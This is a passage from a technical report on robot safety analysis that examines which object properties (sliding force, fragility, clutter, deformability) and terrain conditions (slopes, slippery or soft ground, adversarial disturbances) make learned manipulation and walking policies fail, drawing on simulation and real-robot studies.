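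Containers cause a similar problem, because a force that is safe for a hand can crack a jar or pierce a can. Bearman recalls an accident at a New Jersey fulfilment centre in 2018, when a robot punctured an aerosol can of bear repellent. More than 50 workers received treatment on site and 24 went to hospital. He says the robot did what it was designed to do, but the safety system had not accounted for what the robot was carrying. A separation distance based on braking would not have protected people from the spray.

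A robot can cause harm without unusual force or speed. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, the roboticist George Pappas observes that pouring hot water into a mug is fine but pouring it onto someone's hand is not. The arm could move the same way in both cases.

To prevent accidents like the bear-repellent one, Bearman recommends assessing each site before the robot arrives for risks such as potholes, uneven floors and tight passages. So even this strong case for limits includes a list of conditions, though the list describes the site and not the policy's weaknesses. The constructed examples below show how engineers could extend that list by asking what each protection assumes.

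| Protection | What it assumes | Condition that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Separation distance | Robot can brake at the expected rate | Oil on the floor |
| Detection of people | Sensors can recognise anyone nearby | Worker crouching behind a pallet |
| Force limit | Load is blunt and no heavier than expected | Knife in the gripper |
| Speed limit | Load stays in the grip | Wet, full paint tin |
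| Controlled stop | Robot can keep its balance | One foot on a loose rug |
| Any of these | Object does not release anything harmful | Can under pressure |

This list is much shorter than a list of everything that might cause the policy to make a mistake. For example, a striped tablecloth might make a robot reach for the wrong place. If the robot is empty-handed, a working force limit keeps it pressing only gently on the table, so the developers can set the condition aside, but they have to keep it on the list if the robot is carrying boiling water.

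## Can object properties be stated as conditions in advance?

An engineer can list "mass above 8 kg" as a triggering condition before testing a robot, but the entry is useful only if the robot starts to behave differently near 8 kg. *A Reach-to-Push Curriculum for Learning Non-Prehensile Loco-Manipulation Across Object Families* (Temesgen, Zou and colleagues, 2026) provides a good test of this. It describes a simulated four-legged robot trained with reinforcement learning to push boxes and cylinders to a goal with its arm. The simulator supplied the exact position and orientation of every object, so poor perception cannot explain the robot's failures.

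### Pushing against friction

The training objects had masses from 2 to 8 kg and coefficients of friction from 0.6 to 1.2. Temesgen and colleagues tested the policy on 500 new boxes and 500 new cylinders in each of six conditions. An attempt succeeded if, after 30 seconds, the object was upright and within 10 cm of the goal. Boxes also had to be within 10° of the goal orientation.

| Test objects | Success with boxes | Success with cylinders |
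|---|---|---|
| Like the training objects | 77.0% | 90.2% |
| Heavier (8 to 18 kg) | 36.4% | 41.4% |
| More slippery (friction 0.1 to 0.6) | 69.0% | 88.6% |
| Centre of mass up to 10 cm off-centre in each direction | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Heavier, more slippery and off-centre | 69.2% | 87.0% |
| Unfamiliar dimensions | 57.2% | 77.4% |

The success rate was lowest when the objects were only made heavier. It was about twice as high when they were just as heavy but also slippery and off-centre.

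The explanation is the force needed to slide an object across a level floor, *F* = μ*mg*. The largest such force in training was 1.2 × 8 × 9.81, or about 94 newtons. A 16 kg box with a coefficient of friction of 0.3 needs only 47 newtons, although both values are far outside their training ranges. A 10 kg box with a coefficient of 1.0 needs 98 newtons, even with friction inside the training range and mass only slightly above it.

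Failures rise sharply with this force. Only 0.5% of objects that needed less than 90 newtons never got within 50 cm of the goal, compared with 64% to 88% of those that needed more than 120 newtons. In the test with heavier objects, 70% needed more than 94 newtons. In the combined test, low friction kept 98% of objects below that value.

The condition is therefore better stated as a limit on the force needed to move the object than as separate limits on mass and friction. Limits of 8 kg and a friction coefficient of 1.2 would exclude the 16 kg box that needs only 47 newtons. A mass limit alone is not enough either, because the same box needs 141 newtons if the coefficient is 0.9. A force limit of 90 newtons covers both properties, and a robot could check it without knowing either. It would push gradually harder, measure the force at its wrist, and stop if the object had not moved at 90 newtons.

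The reason the policy fails above 94 newtons is less clear. Temesgen and colleagues conclude that the policy was limited to the range of forces used in training. But they trained on only one range of forces for these shapes, and a robot whose feet began to slip at about 100 newtons would produce similar results. Training a second policy on heavier boxes would show which explanation is right. The cause affects what engineers do under clause 8, because they can fix a gap in the training data by retraining, but a hardware limit means changing the robot or its operational design domain.

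### Toppling and overshooting

A box that the robot cannot move is usually harmless, but a tall cabinet can injure someone if it falls on them. Of the objects no taller than they were wide, 0.2% toppled, compared with 82% of those more than four times as tall as wide.

Suppose a robot pushes a box of width *w* and mass *m* at height *h* above the floor, and the coefficient of friction between box and floor is μ. The box starts to slide when the push reaches μ*mg*, and starts to tip over its far bottom edge when the push reaches *mgw*/2*h*. It therefore tips before it slides if *h* > *w*/2μ, whatever its mass. A box 30 cm wide with a coefficient of friction of 0.8 tips if the robot pushes it more than about 19 cm above the floor. With a coefficient of 0.3, the robot can push as high as 50 cm without tipping it.

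The height-to-width ratio is a weaker boundary than the sliding force because the policy chooses where to push. A policy that always pushed near the floor could move much taller cabinets safely. Retraining can also shift the boundary. Temesgen and colleagues trained their policy further so that it would leave objects at the goal. Its average success rose from 60.6% to 70.0%, but toppling among boxes with unfamiliar dimensions also rose, from 13.6% to 17.0%.

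Low friction makes an object easier to move but harder to stop. Of the objects with a friction coefficient below 0.2, 18% left the goal after reaching it, compared with 3.1% of those in the training range. Small corrective pushes sent them sliding. A list of conditions for this robot would need a lower limit on friction as well as an upper limit on force.

Failures in which the object stopped short of the goal depended more on the task than on the object. The share of objects that stopped short rose from 7% for required turns of less than 30° to 16% for turns of 90° to 150°. These failures were common even with objects whose properties were all within the training ranges, so limits on object properties would not have prevented them.

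### Gripping without breaking

A gripper has to press hard enough to hold an object without breaking it. Most simulated benchmarks treat objects as perfectly rigid, so a policy that would crush a real egg can still get full marks. Park, In and colleagues (2026), in *MANIPHYSICSBENCH*, added a damage check to two existing benchmarks, SimplerEnv and LIBERO. It works as follows:

1. For every grasp that lasts at least 0.2 seconds, the simulator records where the two jaws touch the object, in which direction they press, and the largest force they sustain.
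2. After the attempt, a separate program divides a model of the object into small elements, whose stiffness and strength come mainly from published measurements.
3. The program squeezes the model between two silicone pads at the recorded place until it reaches a damage criterion. For an egg, this is the first crack in the shell. For a boiled potato, it is permanent deformation of 1% of the volume.
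4. If the recorded force exceeds the force at which this happens, the object counts as damaged.

Some of the models were compared with published laboratory tests. The eggshell model, for example, predicted the breaking loads of half-eggshells to within 8% to 21% without being fitted to the test data.

The table below gives the forces per jaw and the SimplerEnv results of ten public vision-language-action models, with 12 attempts per model and object. The damage force is a median because it varies with the grasp.

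| Object | Force to lift it (N) | Force that damages it (N) | Task success | Success without damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egg | 0.4 | 5.1 | 45.0% | 0.8% |
| Boiled potato | 0.6 | 8.2 | 60.0% | 0.8% |
| Strawberry | 0.2 | 6.4 | 55.0% | 9.2% |
| Cherry tomato | 0.6 | 11.0 | 73.3% | 65.0% |
| Small paper cup | 0.01 | 1.8 | 33.3% | 3.3% |
| Plastic portion cup | 0.01 | 1.6 | 23.3% | 1.7% |
| Walnut | 0.1 | 63.5 | 56.7% | 56.7% |

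Across the six fragile objects, the models completed the task in 48.3% of attempts, but only 13.5% of attempts did so without damage. For the egg and the potato, only one of 120 attempts each completed the task without damage. Twelve models did worse overall on LIBERO, averaging 12.3% for task completion and 1.9% for completion without damage.

These failures occur because the models close the gripper almost fully on everything, which exceeds the force that cracks an eggshell. The range of safe forces is not impossibly narrow. A 60-gram egg weighs about 0.6 newtons, so even with a coefficient of friction of 0.12, typical of rubber on ice, each jaw needs to press with only about 2.5 newtons, half the force that cracks the shell.

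Park and colleagues link this habit to the training data, which often labels the gripper only as open or closed. In these simulators, each jaw's force rises by roughly one newton for every millimetre that the object holds it short of its target. A target about five millimetres inside the shell is therefore enough to crack an egg.

To test this explanation, the researchers retrained one of the models, QwenGR00T, with new labels. A language model picked out demonstrations with fragile objects. In 8,836 of 53,192 demonstrations, the researchers replaced the "closed" labels with closing distances that depended on the object. Where they had estimates of both the force needed to lift an object and the force that would damage it, they aimed for the midpoint between the two.

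Success without damage rose from 13.9% to 25.0%, but overall success fell from 70.8% to 38.9%. With 12 attempts per object, the gain amounts to eight more successes without damage, seven with potatoes and one with a cherry tomato. Both versions damaged every egg and cup they moved successfully. The new labels did not distinguish paper cups from plastic ones, which may explain the result for cups.

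When Park and colleagues gave the retrained model a slippery ice cube, it closed the gripper almost as far as the original had, so it had not simply learned to grip everything weakly. It succeeded in seven of 12 attempts, compared with six for the original. However, the two versions also differed in training data and method, so the labels may not account for the whole change.

All these results come from simulation, and nobody has checked the damage verdicts against real grasps. The verdicts also depend on how stiffly the gripper responds. Halving the recorded forces would raise success without damage to at most 24.9%, and doubling them would lower it to 3.6%. Both figures are far below 48.3%, so the main finding does not depend on the exact stiffness. The check ignores damage from drops and impacts, and the object does not change shape during the attempt.

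The results support listing "fragile object in the gripper" as a condition before any test. They give less support for assigning each object a single damage force, because that force depends on where the jaws hold the object. The portion cup survived 57.1% of successful attempts on LIBERO but 7.1% on SimplerEnv.

A cracked egg also injures nobody. A paper cup matters more for safety because it may hold hot coffee. In the model of a takeaway cup, the wall deforms permanently at a median of 3.2 newtons per jaw.

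### Weak correlations inside the training range

Johnson, Alessi and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot Whole-Body Manipulation with a Large-Scale Soft Robotic Torso*, found a much weaker link between an object's properties and success. Their robot wraps two soft, air-powered arms around a box and lifts it against its chest. In simulation, the learned policy lifted 94.1% of 1,000 boxes with random sizes and masses. The rank correlation with success, which measures the strength of a relationship on a scale from −1 to 1, was only 0.14 for the height of the box and −0.08 for its mass. On this evidence, an engineer would have little reason to list either property as a triggering condition.

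But all the boxes came from the ranges used in training, where the pushing policy also moved almost everything. The correlations are also stronger than they look, because a correlation with success cannot be large when failures are rare. Only 59 attempts failed. Even if these had been the 59 shortest boxes, so that height predicted every outcome, the correlation would have been only √3 × √(0.059 × 0.941), or about 0.41. Compared with that maximum, 0.14 is a modest effect. Johnson and colleagues think short boxes are harder because a safety limit keeps the torso from lowering the arms all the way to the floor.

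They also applied repeated downward forces of 100 newtons to the boxes, roughly the weight of 10 kg. The success rate fell to 85.0%, a much smaller drop than the pushing robot's, perhaps because soft arms give way and adjust to the load. But the number of boxes that tipped rose from 25 to 100.

On the real robot, the policy succeeded in 22 of 25 attempts. All three failures were slips with the same box, 20 cm wide and 20 cm deep. Johnson and colleagues traced the slips to a protective cover they had fitted to one arm after training, which jammed against the other arm when the two closed around the narrow box. An engineer who had recorded only the properties of the boxes might have listed "narrow box" as the triggering condition, but the same box might cause no trouble with a different cover.

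A humanoid study gives a result between these two. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Embracing Bulky Objects with Humanoid Robots*, trained a simulated humanoid to carry a single cylinder in its arms, then tested it 30 times with each of several other objects. It never failed with cylinders, cubes or balls of 1 or 3 kg. At 7 kg, it succeeded in 28 of 30 trials with the cylinder, 26 with the ball and 24 with the cube. Mass clearly matters by 7 kg, but they ran no tests between 3 and 7 kg to show where the failures begin. The differences between the shapes could be due to chance.

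### Clutter in real warehouses

Clutter has no obvious unit, unlike mass and friction. The best evidence on it from real robots comes from warehouses. *Stow* (2025) reports 100,000 attempts by an Amazon robot to put items into fabric storage bins. The robot uses learned models for perception and planning, but engineers designed its motions.

| Outcome | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Item stored correctly | 85.86% |
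| Item not stored but still in the gripper | 9.31% |
| Something fell to the floor | 3.77% |
| Something was damaged | 0.24% |
| Other problem, such as an item sticking out | 0.82% |

The last three rows count as defects. Defects occurred in 3.60% of attempts when the robot put an item into free space, and in 9.68% when it first had to sweep other items aside with a metal plate. The robot sweeps when a bin is crowded, so the clutter and the harder motion probably both contribute to the higher rate.

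Engineers can measure clutter as clearance, which is the free space in the bin minus the size of the item. The stowing robot already rejects items that would not fit with a set margin to spare. But the free space is hard to measure accurately. Camera estimates were too low by 36 mm on average, with a standard deviation of 40 mm. Using the plate to feel the gap removed almost all of the average error, but the standard deviation was still 34 mm, so a margin of two standard deviations would leave nearly 70 mm of the bin unused.

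Other failures came from properties that are hard to express as a number. In one case, a clear plastic blister pack was partly hidden below the lip of the bin, and its uneven surface made the other items jam when the plate pressed them together. Soft items wrapped around the plate and made it hard for the robot to detect contact with the wall. The robot also gripped every item with 80 newtons, which could damage light boxes. This resembles the problem with eggs in simulation, although here the engineers had chosen the fixed force.

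The drops matter most for safety. At the reported average of 224 items stored per hour, a drop rate of 3.77% means about ten falls an hour for each robot. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025), which tested a picking method in about 17,000 real attempts, explains why some failures are much more disruptive than others. If an item stays in its container, the robot can try again. If it falls, someone may have to remove it, or it may get in the way of other robots. Even a drop that hurts nobody can therefore bring a person within reach of the arm.

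### Double picks and damaged packages

Clutter can also make a robot pick up several objects instead of one. *ARMBench* (Mitash, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents data from more than 235,000 picks by a suction robot in an Amazon warehouse. The robot often picked up several objects at once when a container was very cluttered, held several copies of the same object, or mixed objects of very different sizes. A double pick can be a safety problem because the load is heavier than the inventory record implies, so any speed or force limit that engineers calculated for one item may be too high.

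The number of objects in a container partly predicts how well a vision model will outline them. Mitash and colleagues trained a model to outline each object and scored it on a scale from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.95 with up to five objects and 0.38 with more than 26. If the model outlines two objects as one, the robot may pick up both.

However, a low count is not sufficient for a high score. The same model scored 0.11 on containers packed with copies of a single object, although these images averaged fewer than four outlines. The model was trained on mixed containers, so the low score probably reflects both unfamiliar images and the difficulty of telling identical objects apart. On containers from a different warehouse, it scored 0.25.

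A robot could instead detect a double pick after it happens and stop before carrying the load further. A basic image classifier caught only 34% of double picks, with false alarms on 5% of normal picks. Another model checked videos for packages that had opened or come apart, and caught 73% with 13% false alarms. Mitash and colleagues say that warehouses typically need to catch more than 95% with less than 1% false alarms. A weight sensor in the arm might detect double picks better, since it would not depend on the cameras' view.

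Damage is easier to recognise in factories. In *Kaputt*, Höfer, Henning and colleagues (2025) introduce a newer Amazon dataset for finding defects in logistics. They note that the best methods already score up to 99.9% on manufacturing benchmarks, but these benchmarks show a limited number of object types in tightly controlled positions.

The gripper also affects which object arrangements cause failures. *TetraGrip* (Torrado, Levin and colleagues, 2025) describes a gripper with four suction cups that extend separately. It raised success with stacked objects by 22.86% compared with a single cup, and it could pick up an object hidden by another one, which the single cup could not. "Object behind another object" is therefore a potential triggering condition for the single-cup gripper but not for the four-cup one.

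### Objects that change shape

Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid object, but a deformable object modelled as *N* particles needs 3*N*. *DeformGen* (Lin, Zhang et al., 2026) trained four kinds of policy in simulation with 1,000 generated demonstrations per task, then tested them on shapes that were not used in training. The policies threaded a rope through a clip in 57.5% to 99.0% of attempts and put a stuffed toy in a container in 53.5% to 75.5%, but folded a cloth into a triangle in only 0.5% to 24.0%.

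An unfamiliar shape can cause failures even when the material and the task stay the same. One policy for handling rope learned from demonstrations that varied the rope's position but hardly varied its shape. It succeeded in 94% of attempts when only the position was new, and in 68% when the shape was new too. An analyst could list "rope in an unfamiliar shape" in advance, but there is no single quantity on which to set a threshold. Searches in simulation have shown that small changes in shape can make a policy fail even with rigid objects.

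### When a quantity gives a usable boundary

The force needed to slide an object works well as a condition because failures rise steeply over a narrow range and the robot can measure the force before anything goes wrong. The force that damages an object is less useful while the robot is working, since the robot cannot measure it without causing the damage. Instead, it has to identify the object, such as an egg, and look up a limit, which brings back the perception problems that the pushing experiment avoided. Clearance falls between the two because it is a sensible quantity to use, but current sensors measure it too roughly to distinguish a safe fit from a tight one.

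Engineers can describe transparent packaging, crumpled cloth and many kinds of clutter in advance, then test the robot on samples of each. This gives a failure rate for a category such as "clear blister packs". Engineers can use that rate to estimate risk, but not to determine when the robot should stop. The category may also contain both easy and very hard cases.

Varying one property at a time identifies the cause only if the robot stays the same. Otherwise engineers may record a narrow box as the triggering condition when the cause is a cover on the arm. For the pushing robot, real trials near the proposed limit would be easy to run. A team could add weights to one low, wide crate so that sliding it takes 80, 90, 100 and then 110 newtons, and find the force at which the robot can no longer move it.

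## Do terrain and surface conditions found in tests hold for real legged robots?

Friction and load affect a walking robot at every step. Most published searches for dangerous ground were done in simulation, and how well their results hold on real robots depends on the type of ground. Simulators reproduce the shape of a staircase fairly accurately, but they are much less accurate for mud, gym mats and loose gravel.

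### How a policy feels the ground

A walking policy can work without cameras by using encoders, which measure the angle and speed of each joint, and an inertial sensor, which measures how the body tilts and turns. If a foot catches on a step, the knee stops short of its commanded angle. If a foot slides, the leg moves further than it should and the body starts to tip.

In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) trained a walking policy in simulation for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. A teacher policy first learned to walk using exact data on the terrain and where the robot was touching it. A student policy then learned to copy the teacher using only a history of joint and body readings. The student needs this history because a single reading rarely distinguishes a slip from a normal movement. It learned to lift a trapped foot over an obstacle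 without being programmed to recognise that the foot was trapped.

The simulated ground was always rigid, but the real robots walked through mud, moss and snow, and had no failures in four 60-minute missions in an underground search competition. They also crossed a wet whiteboard, on which a robot using a hand-engineered controller soon fell. An unfamiliar surface is therefore not automatically a triggering condition.

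Cameras and lidar let a robot choose its footholds, but Lee and colleagues note that snow, water and plants interfere with these sensors. The sensors also cannot reliably measure grip, so a robot learns about it mainly through its feet. A robot cannot judge grip from light contact alone, because a foot on ice slides only when the leg pushes sideways. By then, the robot has usually shifted its weight onto that foot.

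### When a foot slips

Suppose a foot presses down with 200 newtons and pushes backwards with 70, so it needs a coefficient of friction of at least 0.35 to avoid slipping. On dry tiles with a coefficient of 0.6, friction can supply up to 120 newtons and the foot holds. If the tiles are wet and the coefficient drops to 0.25, friction can supply only 50 newtons and the foot slips.

A slope makes this worse. A ratio of 0.35 means the force leans about 19° from the vertical. When the foot pushes downhill, as it does when a robot climbs or brakes while descending, the slope angle adds to that lean.

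| Slope | Friction needed to stand still | Friction needed for the same step |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0.35 |
| 5° | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| 10° | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| 15° | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| 25° | 0.47 | 0.98 |

Walking on the dry tiles would therefore fail at about 12°, although a robot could stand on them at 25°. In *Walking on Roofs* (2026), a real Go2, a small four-legged robot made by Unitree, had frequent critical failures when it walked on roof surfaces at 25°. Its controller pushed off as it would on flat ground, and its front feet slipped before it lost its balance. However, most slips happened at discrete features of the roof, not on plain slope, so the friction formula alone would not have predicted many of them.

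Robots also detect slips late. In *SlipSense*, Liu, Cheah and Chuah (2026) walked a Unitree Go1 from a laboratory floor with a friction coefficient of about 0.8 onto a lubricated vinyl sheet with a coefficient of about 0.1. They compared a detector that estimated the foot's speed from joint and body motion with one that used a force and motion sensor inside the foot. The 30 smallest slips that each detector identified correctly averaged 81 mm for the first and 24 mm for the second. These results apply to detectors, and a learned policy might react sooner without classifying a movement as a slip. The foot sensor was also not yet connected to the robot's controller.

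Liu and colleagues labelled slips by how far the foot moved rather than where it stood, because a foot with lubricant left on it can slip on a dry floor. A dry floor is therefore not necessarily safe for a robot that has just walked through oil.

Slippery ground can reduce a robot's grip and also make its estimate of its own speed wrong, because many robots calculate their motion by assuming that a foot on the ground stays still. *TRACE* (2026) tests motion estimates on a powdered board with a friction coefficient below 0.3 and on an air mat, where the assumption fails because the foot sinks.

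### Soft ground, edges and joins

Soft ground gives way under load, so the foot ends up lower than the policy expects and the body tilts. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), humanoid policies trained with the usual randomised physics walked on an uneven, slippery laboratory floor. On a gym mat 6 cm thick, the robot fell with every one of these policies, which differed only in their random starting values. Policies trained with random disturbances to the joint torques crossed the mat every time, so softness was a triggering condition only for the first training method.

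A robot can fail on sand because its feet sink, because they slide, or because the sand gives too little sideways support. *Failure Mechanisms and Risk Estimation for Legged Robot Locomotion on Granular Slopes* (2026) notes that these causes are difficult to tell apart without measuring the forces. Listing "sandy slope" as a triggering condition therefore doesn't identify which quantity to limit.

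*RPL* (2026) describes a humanoid that completed six of ten runs over a full obstacle course. Some runs failed because its feet landed near the edge of a stepping stone or staircase. Its feet were 21 cm long and the stones 25 cm, so even a perfectly centered foot had only 2 cm to spare at each end. An engineer could have calculated this margin beforehand and compared it with the robot's foot placement error.

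A legged robot that copes with two surfaces separately can still have trouble where they meet. In *Keep on Going* (2025), a humanoid with an ordinary policy often tripped where one terrain met another, while a policy trained against deliberate disturbances adapted. Testing gravel and paving separately would miss this problem.

### An attack on a competition-winning controller

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained a second policy to make a walking robot fail. Their main target was a newer ANYmal policy that also senses the shape of the ground, and which a winning team had used in the same underground competition. The attacker could change three things:

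- the speed command, by up to 0.5 m/s forwards or sideways and 0.5 radians per second in turning
- the robot's estimate of its own orientation, by up to 3° around each axis
- the forces on its feet, by up to 15 newtons, to imitate stumbles and slips.

Each value could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds, so an orientation error needed at least 0.4 seconds to go from one extreme to the other. Within these limits, no single kind of change made the robot fall, but any two kinds combined did.

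On the real robot, Shi and colleagues used only the commands and orientation errors, because they could not reproduce the forces accurately. On flat ground, as in simulation, the attack destabilised the robot with errors of up to 3° but not with errors of up to 2°. Motion capture showed that the real robot's orientation error sometimes reached almost 3° on an indoor floor, so errors of this size are realistic. Their timing is less realistic, because the attack is timed using the robot's state to have the worst effect. The study does not estimate how often such a sequence would occur by chance.

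The attacker used stairs only in simulation because a real fall on stairs would have been too dangerous. On the simulated stairs, it first turned the robot towards the edge and then made it fall. On flat ground, it attacked without turning the robot. The danger came from the combination of the stairs and the command, so testing either one alone would not have revealed it.

Failures like this are hard to find without a learned attacker. In simulation, random pushes of up to 100 newtons caused no falls in 1,000 trials of a simpler policy, while a learned attacker caused a fall every time. One hundred volunteers with a background in robotics each had five minutes to push the simulated robot over, and three succeeded.

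Shi and colleagues then retrained the competition policy with a 5% chance of facing the attacker. The new policy withstood orientation errors of up to 5° in simulation and on the robot. It also kept its balance when they disturbed the robot on a wet whiteboard and a mattress, where the original policy quickly lost its balance. The attacker had never changed friction or softness, yet the weaknesses it found in simulation seem to have mattered on real surfaces too.

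### Generating terrain that makes robots fail

*Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park, 2025) describes a search over terrain shapes. An ordinary search tends to return many versions of one failure. A quality-diversity algorithm instead keeps a grid in which each cell represents a different kind of failure, and looks for the hardest terrain for each cell.

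Each terrain was 16 by 8 metres and contained eight overlapping bumps or hollows. Eight numbers set the position, size, steepness, rotation and height of each one, so 64 numbers described a terrain. The algorithm, CMA-MAE, worked roughly as follows:

1. Generate a batch of terrains, and run the robot over each one 20 times from slightly different starts.
2. Add up five penalties: errors in turning, forward speed and sideways speed, hard footfalls, and stumbles.
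3. Choose a cell according to each penalty's share of the total and whether the robot's pelvis hit the ground.
4. Keep the terrain if it scores higher than what the cell already holds. The score rises with the average penalty and falls if the 20 runs differ widely.
5. Shift the distribution of new terrains towards changes that improved the grid, and repeat.

After 1,000 rounds, which took about eight hours on two graphics cards, the grid for the two-legged robot Cassie held 930 terrains. Cassie's pelvis hit the ground on 598 of them. The other 332 caused only milder problems, such as drifting off course. A similar search for ANYmal found 1,129 terrains.

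On a narrow platform of one particular width, Cassie consistently turned to one side. Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues think tests on hand-made terrain might have missed this hard-to-predict behavior. After retraining on generated terrains, Cassie avoided a pelvis collision in 95.7% of runs on unseen terrains from the grid, compared with 87.6% after retraining with difficult random terrains and 74.3% after retraining on hand-made ones.

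All of this happened in simulation. The search did not vary friction or stiffness, and some of the terrains may be unrealistic or impossible to cross.

Parameswaran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FCTS*, build new terrain from the places where a policy fails. They run 512 trials on each of a set of test terrains and find the point where the robot most often stops. They record the cause, the robot's tilt, a height map of the surrounding 8 by 8 metres and images of the scene. A language model then writes three terrains, one that reproduces the failure, one that varies it and one that combines the two. The policy spends half its training time on these and half on older terrain, so that it does not forget what it has learned.

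Each round of training is expensive, so the method also has to decide which saved policy to train next. It scores each one as

*S* = *Q* + *c*√*N*ₚ / (1 + *N*)

where *Q* is the best result reached so far from that policy, *N* the number of times the search has visited it, *N*ₚ the same count for the policy it came from, and *c* a constant. The second term favours policies that the search has rarely tried. In 24 hours, it can complete about 25 rounds.

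Parameswaran and colleagues tested the results on simulated copies of two real sites, made from scans. The table gives the share of runs that reached the end of the route. The debris figures are for routes graded by how uneven the ground was.

| Site and difficulty | Best earlier method | FCTS |
|---|---|---|
| Debris, easy | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| Debris, medium | 28.4% | 85.8% |
| Debris, hard | 14.9% | 44.7% |
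| Debris, very hard | 0.8% | 11.4% |
| Exposed beams, medium | 25.0% | 10.2% |
| Exposed beams, hard | 23.8% | 27.7% |

The gains on debris are large, although part of them probably comes from selecting the saved policy that did best on the scanned site. In the hardware test, a Boston Dynamics Spot crossed one course with a pallet, a raised block and stairs. This shows that the policy works on a real robot, but not that the failures that shaped it would have happened on one.

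The failure record may be more useful to a SOTIF analyst than the retrained policy, because it gives the location, the cause and the local shape of the ground. These are most of what an entry for a potential triggering condition needs.

### Where a robot stays upright

Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling*, map the conditions in which a robot stays upright, instead of collecting ones in which it falls. They tested controllers for three two-legged robots, including Cassie and Digit, entirely in simulation. Their method divides conditions such as walking speed, slope and push force into small cells and starts by assuming that most are safe. Each run starts from one of these cells and lasts up to ten seconds. If the robot falls, the method removes the cell and any cells that earlier runs had linked to it, and tests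 nearby ones next. It stops after *N* safe runs in a row, where

*N* ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

With ε = 0.02 and β = 0.001, *N* is 342. The tester can then be 99.9% confident that at most 2% of runs from the remaining cells end in a fall.

The safe regions were irregular and differed between left and right. A simulated Cassie survived 100 trials with a forward or backward push of 40 newtons combined with a 25-newton push from the left. When the 25-newton push came from the right, it fell in five of ten trials. Weng and colleagues traced this to a sideways drift of less than 5 cm in ten seconds. The robot drifted left when walking at 0.2 m/s and right at 0.4 m/s, so its weaker side depended on its speed. A triggering condition listed only as "sideways push above 25 newtons" would therefore be wrong for one side or the other.

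At least one failure found in simulation resembled a failure on a real robot. In simulation, Cassie fell under another controller when its speed command switched between fast and slow at a moderate rate, but not when the switching was slower or faster. According to Weng and colleagues, a real Digit robot running its factory controller could also fall when someone moved the joystick back and forth repeatedly, though later firmware seems to have fixed this.

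The method averaged 619 runs per map, of which 116 ended in a fall or a failed start. On a real robot, that many runs would take less than two hours of walking but cause many falls. The maps did not include friction, and adding it would multiply the number of cells.

In the later study *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor*, Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023) hit a real Digit robot 36 times with a 6.4 kg air-driven ram. A loose harness kept the robot from reaching the floor. With a partly learned controller, Digit recovered from an impact at 3.214 m/s and fell after one at 3.216 m/s. With the manufacturer's controller, it fell at 3.89 m/s but recovered at 4.23 m/s. The tests did not control where the robot was in its stride, which may explain much of this inconsistency. For a walking robot, a threshold such as "impact above 3.2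 m/s" therefore has to be expressed as a probability of falling, estimated from many repeated tests.

### From the simulator to real ground

Some recent results suggest that simulation predicts real walking well. In *SSR* (2026), a humanoid's success rates on gaps and platforms in the laboratory were close to those in simulation. The robot also walked 1.3 km outdoors in 40 minutes, over stairs, rough ground and grassy slopes, without a misstep. If each step was 30 cm, it took about 4,300 steps, which gives 95% confidence that the misstep rate on similar ground is below one in 1,400. A rate just under that limit would still mean about nine missteps in a two-hour shift at the same pace.

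In *High-speed control and navigation for quadrupedal robots on complex and discrete terrain* (2025), researchers sanded down a four-legged robot's rubber feet to make it slip, and it still landed safely on its next foothold in all five trials. This is encouraging, but five successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%.

Other results show the opposite. *LoComposition* (2026) compares two policies on a real Go2. The policy that had mastered harder terrain in simulation completed none of five attempts at a course with two platforms and a downward ramp, while the other completed four. The policy that failed also exceeded the robot's operating limits much more, which may explain why the ranking reversed on the real robot.

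Loose and soft ground accounts for many of the unexpected failures. *TransCurriculum* (2026) suggests that some of its Go1's failures came from pebbles and broken rock, which reduced traction and were not modelled in its simulator. *ForEnt* (2026) records a Go2 walking 1.7 km through forest at eight sites. The robot got stuck when a leg hit the raised edge of a log, when its feet sank into loose soil, and when its body came to rest on a branch with its feet partly off the ground. A terrain search could find the log and branch cases from shape alone, but would need a soil model to find the sinking case.

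Soil models introduce their own errors. In *Do Earth-Trained Humanoid Controllers Walk on the Moon?* (2026), some simulated humanoids tipped over on sand, but the recorded data are not enough to tell whether they lost their balance or the soil model produced false forces. Running the same test in a second simulator is an easy but partial check. *Perceptive Behavior Foundation Model* (2026) did this, and the share of terrain trials completed fell from 94.0% to 89.1%. Real falls are also of little use for correcting a simulator. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) reports that including them in the data did not help because they were too chaotic.

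Simulated slips also may not reproduce a slippery floor. Shi and colleagues imitated a slip by applying a small force to the foot, and other researchers give the foot a sudden sideways speed. Both methods disturb the foot from outside, while the floor may still grip normally. On a wet floor, the next foot may slip too, just when the robot needs it to recover, so a policy that passes the simulated test could still fall.

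Neither the quality-diversity study nor *FCTS* built any of its failing terrains to see whether a real robot would fall there too. Goel and colleagues did the equivalent for objects by printing their deformed plugs. A team could use plywood to build ten terrains from the grid and ten random ones of similar height, then walk a robot in a harness over each 20 times. Until someone does, the failing terrains are potential triggering conditions. Failures on terrains with only steps, gaps and edges are more likely to recur on a real robot than failures on terrains with soil or water.

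### When a fall is hazardous

A Go2 that gets stuck on a log in an empty forest has failed its task, but on a roof the same robot could slide over the edge and injure someone below. If it weighs 15 kg and falls six metres, it lands with about 880 joules of energy, more than the average humanoid releases when it topples on level ground.

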